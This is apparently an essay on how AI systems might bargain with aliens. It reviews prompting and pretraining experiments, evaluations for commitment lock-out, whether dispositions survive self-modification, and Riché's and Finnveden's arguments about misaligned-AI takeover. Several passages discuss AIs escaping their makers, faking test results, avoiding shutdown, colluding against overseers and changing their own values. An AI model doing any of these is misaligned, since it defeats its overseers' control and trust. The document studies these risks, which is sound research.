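The experiment tests only the target's behavior. ScamCo is a character in a text, so no real threatener had to choose between the two threats or be convinced that the model treats them alike. The paper suggests that later tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

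The model could also only give in or refuse. The method works when a threat leaves only those two responses, but a war between civilizations would offer many more. If David could answer the rumors with a positive advertising campaign, it would be unclear what he should do when ScamCo burns money instead. B would have the same difficulty at the border. When A threatens to wreck B's galaxies, B can evacuate them, fortify them or strike first, and none of these has an obvious equivalent when A threatens to burn its own galaxies.

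### Steering models towards the cosmic host

A project from March 2026, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, tested whether written principles can make a model respect the preferences of a cosmic host, as Bostrom recommends. It put a *constitution*, a document setting out how an AI should reason and behave, into the prompt and didn't train any models. The constitution started as 37 clauses modeled on principles Anthropic has published for its Claude models. Six simulated delegates with different ethical outlooks proposed amendments to each clause, and a language model merged these into a constitution that treats the host as either 10% or 90% likely to exist.

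The models then ranked three answers to each of 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. One answer put human welfare first, one put reducing suffering first, and one followed the host's norms. Most of the tests used three runs.

Gemini 3 Pro ranked the host's answer first 18% of the time without a constitution and 35% with the 90% constitution. The share fell by 15 points with the 10% constitution. Claude Opus 4.6 moved only 3 points towards the host with the 90% constitution, or about one scenario in 30.

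The same constitution affected other models differently. Claude Opus 4.5 chose human welfare 18 points less often, but most of that shift went to reducing suffering, and only 4 points went to the host. GPT-5.1 chose the host less often. One reason is that the constitution also tells models to prevent severe suffering before anything else. In one scenario, keeping a machine running serves cosmic coordination but means intense suffering for trillions of simulated beings. Several models switched from siding with the host to siding against it when given the constitution. Makers who give B several principles at once would have to test how those principles combine.

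To find out which part of the constitution caused the change, the author wrote another version that doesn't mention aliens, simulations or human welfare. It mostly tells the model to choose as if setting a policy for all similar agents, and to keep its commitments. Gemini 3 Pro's share of host answers rose by 25 points with this version, more than with the full one, which suggests the model was responding to the decision theory rather than to talk of aliens. However, the shorter version also leaves out the rule about suffering, which had stopped some models from siding with the host, so its absence may explain part of the difference.

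Separate questions about Newcomb's problem give some support to the first explanation. With the 90% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro's answers moved 29 points towards evidential decision theory. Claude Opus 4.5's answers moved 12 points, even though it hardly moved towards the host, so a model can apparently adopt the reasoning without adopting Bostrom's conclusion.

Google retired Gemini 3 Pro on March 9, 2026, and the author repeated part of the test on its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new model started out favoring the host less. The full constitution moved it 12 points instead of 17, while the version without cosmic content moved it 26 points, almost the same as before. Google presumably did not intend these changes, so a routine update can alter such a disposition by accident.

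These figures are also quite uncertain. Each percentage is based on 90 answers, from three runs of 30 scenarios. If all 90 were independent, chance would produce a gap of 13 points or more about one time in twenty. If the three runs of a scenario always agreed, there would effectively be only 30 answers, and the corresponding gap would be about 22 points. Using the same scenarios in both conditions should reduce the noise somewhat. Gemini's 17-point rise is therefore suggestive, while a 3-point change could easily be chance.

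The author calls the work exploratory and lists several other problems. Language models wrote the scenarios, and it's unclear whether the tested models were reasoning or matching patterns. Giving Gemini a constitution of similar length and structure, but with a decision theory that makes no sense, would help test this. If its answers shifted as much as they did with the original constitution, it probably wasn't following the argument. There is already some reason to doubt how closely it read the text. In two group discussions based on the 10% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro insisted that the document expressed high confidence in the host, even though the other models quoted the actual wording to it. By March 25, the author could no longer reproduce this behavior.

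A constitution in the prompt may also be too weak to override what a model learned in training. In one conversation between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, one copy was asked to be slightly more sympathetic to the host and the other to be critical. After about 24 turns, the sympathetic copy had essentially given up its position. If B's openness to compromise depended on a text it had read, A might be able to talk B out of it.

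*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* has since extended its tests to games such as Stag Hunt, in which two players do best if both cooperate, but each risks doing worse if the other doesn't. It also tries to shift a model's decision theory by changing its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Both are closer to bargaining than asking a model to rank answers to a myth, which matters because an AI that praises cooperation in a story might still insist on 59 galaxies in a negotiation.

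### Testing for commitments that rule out better bargaining

A model may also do harm by committing too early. An early choice causes *lock-out* if it removes a later agent's ability or incentive to bargain in a better way. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes planned tests of whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs).

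Suppose a user asks a model to draft orders for a fleet that will attack unless it receives 59 galaxies, with no way to call off the attack. The model would fail if it simply wrote the orders. A better answer would point out that the orders could allow an alternative to war, such as honoring the result of a simulated war. The planned tests also cover other failures, such as never suggesting an SPI when one is clearly advisable, misunderstanding what an SPI is, or making a commitment without using the available time and tools to look for alternatives. DiGiovanni wants to start with ordinary chats and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents.

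The tests focus on unambiguous mistakes. Training a model to avoid commitments in general could backfire, and DiGiovanni mentions the risk that the model would delay commitments that make SPIs possible. He expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts and is unsure how well evidence from current AIs will apply to future ones.

Since the agenda appeared in April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk has posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely lock out SPIs, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. The update gives no failure rates, and the group says its very small capacity has limited progress. The group's guide, *Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning*, describes how to run such tests and gives a rough account of which mistakes count as unambiguous.

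The group is also building a benchmark of how well models reason about SPIs. One planned task is to find places where a document confuses different meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs". This is the distinction between participation independence and foreknowledge independence, which human researchers are still trying to define. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material.

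Better reasoning would help B avoid mistakes, but an AI can understand SPIs perfectly and still decline to use them. A high score on the benchmark would therefore be stronger evidence of B's competence than of its disposition.

### What the training text leaves behind

Prompts and fine-tuning come late in a model's development. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant in *post-training*. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether the text about AI in a model's pretraining data affects how the model later behaves.

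The researchers trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then tested each model on thousands of questions that offered two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. Some questions described situations covered in the added documents, and others did not.

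| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of the good examples lasted through post-training. All four models went through the same post-training and were then prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model whose initial training included documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Adding the documents about well-behaved AIs only in the last tenth of initial training gave most of the benefit.

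It is harder to explain why, after post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to remove in post-training. Developers therefore can't assume that a story about a ruthless AI will make a model more ruthless, or that removing the story from the training data will make the model safer.

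The study didn't measure bargaining, but developers could in principle write documents in which AIs refuse extortion, look for compromises, and treat surrogate threats like real ones. DiGiovanni similarly mentions adding good material on SPIs to the training data as a simple measure AI companies could take.

A surrogate goal would be harder to instill this way than honesty, because B has to concede to surrogate threats at the right rate, whereas fewer misaligned choices are always better. If later training makes B concede less often to surrogate threats alone, A goes back to threatening what B's makers value. Fine-tuning on matched pairs of threats can aim at a particular rate. Nobody has shown that pretraining on general text about surrogate goals can do the same, so pretraining looks better suited to instilling broad habits, such as caution about irreversible commitments.

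### Whether a disposition would survive self-modification

In these experiments, a disposition had to survive at most one further round of training. By the time B reaches the border, it may have redesigned itself thousands of times. If each redesign has a 1% chance of destroying a disposition, the chance that it survives 100 redesigns is 37%. For the disposition to have at least an even chance of surviving 10,000, the risk from each redesign would have to be below about one in 14,000.

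B can reduce accidental losses by testing each new version against the old one, but it will test only for what it wants to keep. Whether a disposition lasts therefore depends more on whether B wants its successors to have it, once B understands it, than on how firmly the original training instilled it.

Some of the habits in the experiments would probably not last. Giving in to threats about salty bread is a mistake by almost any standard, and a more capable AI would presumably correct it. A habit of refusing threats is more likely to last, because B can see that an agent known to refuse threats receives fewer of them. A surrogate goal is less likely to last than refusal, because B may want to remove it, as Yudkowsky feared.

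An AI's decision theory may be different, because greater intelligence doesn't necessarily correct it. In the earlier example of the two copies, a copy that reasons causally takes the dollar and sees no reason to regret it afterward, since giving would have left it a dollar worse off. A smarter version could reason the same way. DiGiovanni notes that such attitudes don't correct themselves, and asks whether the attitudes of early AIs and humans could therefore influence how willing later AIs are to use SPIs.

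This makes the decision-theoretic leanings of current models worth measuring, but it doesn't show that those leanings will last. A constitution in the prompt moved Gemini 3 Pro's answers by 29 points, so those answers can't have reflected a very settled view. A later model might settle on a view for reasons unrelated to its predecessors' answers.

The three-step method may not last in an AI that can inspect itself. It works because the model that decides whether to concede isn't told that the original threat was harmless to the user. If B can read its own code, it will find the detection and translation steps and realize that any threat it considers may be a translation of a harmless one. It might then refuse more often or delete the translator. The method would last only if B understood why conceding at the same rate protects its makers and chose to keep doing so.

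Makers might try to prevent such changes by forbidding B to alter its values without human approval. DiGiovanni points out that this could also prevent an AI from adopting a useful surrogate goal, because it could never get permission if a war between AIs had wiped out humanity. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to ask for approval.

That exception would apply almost all the time to an AI that travels far from Earth. B would decide alone what counts as a surrogate goal, so if it wanted to change its values for other reasons, it could call the new goal a surrogate. The makers could avoid this by installing the surrogate goal before B leaves and keeping the ban strict, but then B couldn't replace the surrogate if it turned out to be poorly chosen.

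Current tests are better evidence about the methods than about B itself. They show that researchers can specify a bargaining disposition precisely enough to measure it, and that in older models they can produce it in simple cases without much damage to other behavior. They provide very little evidence about what a system would keep if it could choose. Tice and colleagues come close to testing this when they ask a model that is designing its successor whether to give the successor the developers' goals or preserve the model's own values, but the model only states a preference and doesn't build anything.

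A more direct experiment would give a model a surrogate goal, let it choose its successor's training examples, and check whether the successor still responds to both kinds of threat at the same rate. Researchers could repeat this for several generations. If the rates diverged within a few generations, there would be little reason to expect them to match at a border hundreds of millions of years from now. If they stayed equal, that would be encouraging, though a model that keeps a surrogate goal because it has never thought of removing it may behave quite differently from one that has considered removing it.

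## Whether any of this should change decisions made now

Suppose B, the AI from Earth, first meets another civilization in 500 million years. People today could try to settle how it should bargain then, or leave the question to whoever is in charge later. Leaving it is the natural policy, because anyone who decides later will have more information. B's descendants will have had hundreds of millions of years to think, may have learned a good deal about other minds, and may see the other civilization's territory millions of years before they reach it.

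In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden is inclined to defer most questions about what humanity should eventually do, and he asks only whether anything is urgent. The main way to help those who will decide later is to leave them a healthy civilization that is good at philosophy, which he notes we already had reason to want. DiGiovanni concedes that AIs powerful enough to cause a catastrophic conflict will probably use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) without anyone's help. His group plans to leave some of its conceptual questions to future AI research assistants.

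Deferring the choice can be worth much more than making it now. Suppose people today would pick the better of two dispositions 60% of the time, and wiser successors would pick it 90% of the time. If the right choice gains one unit and the wrong one loses one, our choice is worth 0.2 units on average and theirs is worth 0.8. Installing our choice therefore helps only if they never get to make their own. If they are about to lose that chance, preserving it is worth four times as much as installing our choice.

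### How successors could lose the choice

DiGiovanni thinks default use of SPIs is likely but not overwhelmingly so, because early AIs or the people directing them could mistakenly rule SPIs out. In *implementation lock-out*, later agents can't use an SPI at all. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could give that approval, the rule would also block the AI from adopting a surrogate goal. The developers in this example want to prevent misalignment and have never thought much about surrogate goals, and a safety reviewer would probably praise their rule.

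In *incentive lock-out*, the agents could still use an SPI, but at least one of them no longer has a reason to. Both hasty commitments and waiting can cause this. DiGiovanni considers the possibility that SPIs are harder to agree on once one side has moved first. If so, an AI that waits to keep its options open might lose them when the other side commits.

He hopes to compile a checklist of simple warning signs for developers and AIs, but he acknowledges that it may be the wrong tool, because most of the danger might come from broad commitment races that no checklist would stop, or from ignorance that a little reading about SPIs would fix.

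Some choices could last even if nobody locks them in. A smarter AI doesn't necessarily abandon its predecessor's decision theory, since each theory looks fine by its own standards. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, describe several other ways early habits could carry over. One generation of AIs helps build the next, companies reuse training data, and their employees resist changing what they have always done. The public also comes to expect the kind of behavior it saw first. People used to AIs with ethical commitments may be horrified by one that helps with anything legal, while people used to AIs as pure instruments may resent one that refuses.

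The main objection, which MacAskill and Davidson raise themselves, is that competition will eliminate such differences. Companies have to build what customers and governments want, and users can override much of what companies do get to choose through instructions or fine-tuning. MacAskill and Davidson reply that competition still leaves companies a lot of freedom, especially over how an AI acts in rare situations. Constitutional crises, for example, are so infrequent that market pressure won't directly shape how an AI behaves in one.

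First contact is rarer still, so market pressure would neither remove a disposition towards aliens nor preserve it if a redesign happened to damage it. Even MacAskill and Davidson, who argue that AI character is important, expect most of the effect of their work to come before superintelligence, and treat influence on superintelligence itself as only a possibility. Their view supports a decent chance that today's choices matter for decades, but only a slim chance that they matter at a border with aliens hundreds of millions of years from now.

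### An AI that has escaped its makers

Deferring to successors makes sense only if they want roughly what we want. A misaligned AI that took over might be very wise and still pursue something worthless to us. It might also keep dispositions from its training, with nobody left to correct them.

In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Finnveden asks which properties people should prefer in a misaligned AI. He regards this as a backup plan, much worse than building AI that is aligned and accepts correction. Most of the properties he suggests concern how the AI would treat others of comparable power, who could be aliens, other misaligned AIs on Earth, or humans during a period when the AI has escaped but humanity still has a reasonable chance against it. He gives two reasons to care how aliens fare: some may have values that overlap with ours, and evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL)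 might give us a reason to help even those whose values don't.

Each candidate could also do harm, often for reasons that came up in the border dispute:

| Property | How it could help | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| No spite | The AI gains nothing from harming others for its own sake | It may lose a vengeful streak that deterred threats |
| Diminishing returns to resources | It prefers a sure share to a gamble on everything | Others can extort more from it |
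| Evidential rather than causal decision theory | It has a reason to cooperate with distant civilizations | A good predictor can extort it with well-chosen news |
| Porous values, which others can satisfy cheaply | Others can easily offer it something it wants | Anyone can buy influence over it, including the malicious |

Removing spite looks like the safest change. A spiteful agent wants to frustrate others' preferences even when it gains nothing, and an AI can firmly resist extortion without being spiteful. Finnveden suggests that training only on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss, could plausibly produce spite, which developers could test for and avoid. He is much less sure about the other changes, and writes that all of these categories need more analysis of which directions are good. In *Implications of ECL* he finds it very hard to tell which changes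 to a misaligned AI would help if the aim is to cooperate with misaligned AIs far away.

Developers who fail to align an AI may also be unable to shape its other traits. Finnveden acknowledges in a remark quoted by Riché that if AIs disempower humanity, people evidently didn't have much control over the AIs' values. But he answers that some properties may be easier to instill than others. Willingness to accept correction could be an unnatural trait that training rarely produces, while a lack of spite might be common under some training methods. He would study how training data, prompts and methods shape a model's personality. He doubts that fine-tuning alone would be enough, because it may fix only the kinds of cases that developers can test. As a last resort, developers could train several models under different conditions and deploy the one with the best dispositions, though the models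 might guess what the tests were for and fake the results. He estimates that the chance to influence many such traits makes this research perhaps three times as exciting as it would be for alignment alone, not a hundred times.

Even if humans succeed in controlling AI, they could aim for more than control, because humans with an obedient AI could still bind themselves to a foolish demand. An AI that was careful about philosophy might warn them, or defer on questions where there is little evidence and the answers depend mostly on intuition. It might also know when not to learn something. For example, two parties can agree to share their losses if either is ruined, but only while neither knows which of them it will be.

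Giving a misaligned AI *some* human values is risky. An AI that understood exactly what people care about, but had a single sign error in its goals, could be far worse than one that only maximized paperclips. Traits such as an absence of spite don't have this problem, since they don't require the AI to know in detail what would hurt us.

### If aliens would settle the space anyway

Riché's *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* (2025) argues that, if other civilizations exist, human extinction would be a less complete loss than a takeover by misaligned AI. Aliens could eventually use the space that humanity would have settled, but a misaligned AI spreading from Earth would take that space away from them. Discussions of the long-term future often treat the two outcomes as equally complete losses.

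The argument needs two estimates. The first is the share of humanity's cosmic resources that other civilizations would recover if humanity went extinct. Riché's *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025) puts it at 84% or more, based on Cook's model of grabby aliens, and gives a more conservative 64% based on Finnveden's work. The second is how much value aliens would create with each unit of resources, compared with humanity's descendants. Riché guesses 95 to 99% as much and uses 90% to be cautious. Multiplying 84% by 90% gives about 75%, so on these figures extinction would lose only about a quarter of the value people usually assume.

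The 84% figure depends on decision theory. Riché finds the claim mostly wrong for someone who counts only what their own choice causes. Suppose, as a toy example, that two kinds of universe are equally likely. In the empty kind, our civilization could reach 100 units of space, and nobody else would take any of it if we were gone. In the crowded kind, there are 1,000 exact copies of us, too far apart to meet. Each could reach only 10 units, and neighbors would take 9 of those if that copy were gone. An agent who reasons causally counts one civilization in each universe, so it has 110 units at stake, of which others would recover 9, or 8%. An agent who reasons evidentially treats its choice as the choice of all the copies, so the crowded universe counts for 10,000 units instead of 10. Others would then recover 9,000 of 10,100 units, or 89%.

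One of Riché's supporting arguments doesn't depend on any of this. Earth will remain habitable for perhaps another one or two billion years, so if humans died out, another intelligent species might evolve here and settle the same space somewhat later.

Riché then works out where a little effort would do the most good. In the optimistic scenario, alignment has an even chance of success, an aligned AI always spreads through space, and a misaligned one spreads half the time. With these figures, the paper's formulas give the following values. An aligned civilization that spreads is worth 1 and a misaligned one is worth 0. Each value is the gain per unit of probability shifted, ignoring how hard the shift would be.

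| Shift in probability | Space would otherwise stay empty | Aliens recover 75% of the value |
|---|---|---|
| From extinction to spreading, aligned or not | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| From a misaligned AI that spreads to one that stays home | 0 | 0.50 |
| From misaligned to aligned spreading | 1 | 1 |

Preventing extinction by nuclear war or an engineered pandemic becomes much less important, while making sure that whatever leaves Earth is aligned stays just as important. The middle row is new, and it is the reasoning behind Riché's suggestion that developers give early AIs a removable desire not to colonize space. If alignment fails, that desire might still keep the AI from colonizing space, provided the desire survives in an AI that has rejected its developers' other wishes.

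None of this makes it acceptable to release a misaligned AI on the theory that it's just another alien. In response to that suggestion, Riché said that misaligned AIs don't come from the same distribution as alien civilizations, and that releasing one would be strongly negative.

The weakest part of the argument is the estimate of how well aliens would use the space. Riché's *The Convergent Path to the Stars* argues that a series of nearly winner-takes-all races, together with evolution and various filters, narrows the range of agents who end up shaping a space-faring civilization. The other argument is that we know too little to predict a difference, so the estimates should come out about equal. But although the average ratio is near 1, Riché's own 80% range runs from 0.25 to 2. At 0.25, aliens would recover 21% of the value, and preventing extinction would keep most of its importance. At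 2, they would recover 168%, and preventing extinction would do harm.

Finnveden gets a milder result. In *Implications of ECL*, he estimates that if humanity went extinct, aliens would take about two thirds of the space we would otherwise have reached first. He would be surprised if ECL told us to give random alien values more than half the weight of our own. Aliens would then preserve at most about one third of the value at stake (two thirds times one half), so extinction would still lose at least about two thirds. He calls the effect on priorities minor.

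A commenter on *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, who works in astrobiology, thinks the subject is too speculative to guide large donations. They also worry that aliens might behave much as we do without being conscious, so leaving space to them could leave it without any conscious experience. Riché answers that if consciousness affects behavior, evolution has probably selected for it elsewhere too, and if it doesn't, there is no reason to expect aliens' descendants to be more or less conscious than ours. The commenter wasn't persuaded and wanted to see actual aliens tested first.

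Brauner and Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* also accepts that others might settle space if humanity doesn't, but says this may well be worse than if our descendants did. Work against extinction also has a benefit that doesn't depend on whether aliens exist. According to the paper, it often prevents smaller catastrophes that humanity would survive but that could set back its technology and society.

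Riché's assumptions would give B much more reason to concede in the border dispute. Suppose B's makers think A would do 90% as much good with each galaxy as B would. If B gives in and takes 41 galaxies instead of 50, the makers count the nine it hands over as a loss of only 0.9 galaxies. A war would destroy ten galaxies on each side, which they count as a loss of 19. B should then hold out for an even split only if the chance of war is below about 5%. If the makers cared only about B's own galaxies, B should hold out at any chance below 90%. Makers with impartial values might therefore want an AI that concedes much more readily than most of the literature on threats recommends. However, a civilization that arms itself to extort 59 galaxies may not use them 90% as well as B would.

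### Multiplying the chances

Let *c* be the chance that B ever meets anyone, *d* the chance that B's disposition changes how the meeting goes, and *s* the chance that a choice made today both lasts until then and differs from what successors would have chosen anyway. Let *p* be the chance that the choice is in the better direction. If a right choice gains as much as a wrong one loses, the expected benefit of making it is

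*c* × *d* × *s* × (2*p* − 1)

times whatever is at stake in the meeting.

No data determine these numbers. With *c* at 40%, *d* at 10%, *s* at 1% and *p* at 60%, the result is 0.00008. If the better disposition would save B's makers ten galaxies by avoiding the border war, making the choice today is worth 0.0008 of a galaxy in expectation, or about 80 million stars. Nearly anything that affects the far future involves a large number of stars, so the useful comparison is with other work. If B would eventually hold 100,000 galaxies, reducing by one in a million the risk of losing them all to misalignment is worth a tenth of a galaxy, or 125 times as much.

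The comparison reverses if the meeting could decide the fate of everything B owns. The same chain of probabilities is then worth eight galaxies, 80 times as much as the one-in-a-million improvement in alignment. Because the result depends so heavily on one assumption about the stakes, the argument can't support precise rankings.

The last factor differs from the others because it can be negative. If *p* is 50%, the benefit is zero however likely contact is. If *p* is 45%, choosing now does harm, and the harm is larger the more likely it is that aliens are common or that dispositions last. A wrong choice may also lose more than a right one gains. In general, for choosing now to help, *p* has to exceed *L*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain and *L* the loss. If the loss is twice the gain, the threshold is two thirds, so a guess that is right 60% of the time is worse than no guess.

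So it matters a great deal which disposition someone proposes to install. Refusing threats is the better policy only if enough alien civilizations are opportunists who can recognize a refuser, and nobody knows whether they are. It's hard to be more than 50% confident that evidential decision theory is a better choice than causal decision theory. The case for caution about irrevocable commitments is much stronger, because caution helps under most assumptions about which civilizations exist, though not if the other side gains by moving first.

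Some people would refuse to put any number on *p*. Another commenter on *Longtermist implications* argued that because we know so little about aliens, we can't treat their contribution as zero, and we can't justify calling *any* intervention that affects the risk of extinction good or bad overall. This position is consistent, but it gives no more reason to install a disposition than to leave it out.

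### Options, training and surrogate goals

Keeping options open does well in this calculation because it raises the chance that someone with a better *p* makes the choice. It can also take little effort. DiGiovanni wants to persuade AI companies to preserve the option of using SPIs where feasible, and at this stage he isn't asking for expensive or far-reaching changes to training. He puts less emphasis on early adoption of SPIs, partly because asking companies to avoid lock-out is less controversial. A developer could review any rule that forbids an AI to change something and ask what happens when the people who could grant an exception can't be reached.

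Those options are worth less if the AI that inherits them is misaligned. They also help such an AI get what it wants, which may be bad for everyone else. This is another reason to rank alignment first.

Much less has to happen for training AIs to bargain well to matter when the other party is also on Earth. Powerful AIs are very likely to deal with one another within decades, so the disposition needs to last only that long. With *c* at 90%, *s* at 30% and the other factors unchanged, the result is 0.0054, nearly 70 times the figure for aliens. Researchers can also test which direction is better, and that should raise *p*.

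MacAskill and Davidson describe a case in which this could matter. Country A is six months ahead of country B in AI, and B fears that A's systems will depose B's government. If nobody knows how those systems would respond to an order to do so, B may threaten to attack A's data centers. If both countries' AIs follow a constitution that both sides negotiated and can verify, B has less to fear. Finnveden also suggests using AI to help people negotiate. It could search through far more deals than human diplomats can, and a party might lose less face by floating an unattractive proposal through an AI, because it could say the AI had made a mistake.

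But AIs that make deals easily could also make them with each other at the expense of the people overseeing them, so developers would need to both train for openness to compromise and check for collusion. And a habit that works among AIs with a common history may not transfer to aliens who don't share it. Cooperative training is worth doing for its effects on Earth, even if it doesn't help in bargaining with aliens.

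Whether to install surrogate goals now is harder to decide. They probably have to come before an AI's other bargaining commitments, so there is reason to install them early. But nobody yet knows what a good surrogate goal would be, and an early mistake might be hard to undo. For now, it makes sense to experiment where little is at stake. Finnveden proposes giving current language models surrogate goals that they try to preserve when they modify themselves or design their successors. Developers who plan to use surrogate goals later could also keep that plan from influencing how tough they make their AIs in bargaining in the meantime.

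### Hurrying or slowing down

The prospect of meeting aliens is little reason to hurry AI or space settlement, because a delay of years or even centuries would lose so little territory. Sending the first ships early could even do harm if they carry a disposition that their makers come to regret.

A probe's makers could correct its bargaining policy long after launch. Suppose a probe leaves at 0.9 of lightspeed, and its makers find a flaw in the policy a century later. A radio message sent at once would reach the probe 1,000 years after launch, when it was 900 light-years away and had barely begun the trip to another galaxy. At 0.99 of lightspeed, the message would take until year 10,000, which is still early in the trip. The makers would have to build the probe to accept such messages and distinguish them from forgeries. A probe that accepted corrections only for its first million years would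 still give people on Earth a long time to change their minds. This weakens the case for settling B's dispositions before the first launch, so long as nobody launches a probe that can't be corrected.

Slowing AI itself is a more immediate question. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and has asked for "an extra year or two". A two-year delay would put only about one part in 2.75 billion of the reachable volume out of range. If the delay reduced the risk of losing everything to a misaligned AI by more than that, it would be worthwhile.

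The larger worry, which Bostrom raises about global moratoriums, is that a pause might never end. Suppose a two-year pause has a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming permanent. In Riché's optimistic scenario, if space would otherwise stay empty, the pause is worth that risk as long as it shifts more than 0.05 percentage points of probability from misaligned to aligned spreading. If aliens would recover three quarters of the value, the threshold drops to about 0.0125 points, because a permanent halt would lose less. Alien neighbors therefore make a pause easier to justify, provided people use it to improve alignment.

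Riché does mention a way that efforts to pause AI, along with some work on controlling it, could do more harm than good. They might mostly save humanity from early AIs that are strong enough to kill everyone but too weak to spread through space. If humanity then built a stronger misaligned AI that did spread, aliens would be worse off than if the early one had won. Riché thinks it pretty unlikely that this would make such efforts harmful overall. It would also take great confidence in a long chain of guesses to justify letting people die for the sake of hypothetical aliens.

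The case for a pause depends on risks that people face on Earth within years, and the possibility of aliens is far too uncertain to decide it. A pause of a year or two could still help with B's dispositions by giving researchers time to finish the tests for lock-out, try out surrogate goals over several generations of models, and look for rules that accidentally close off options.
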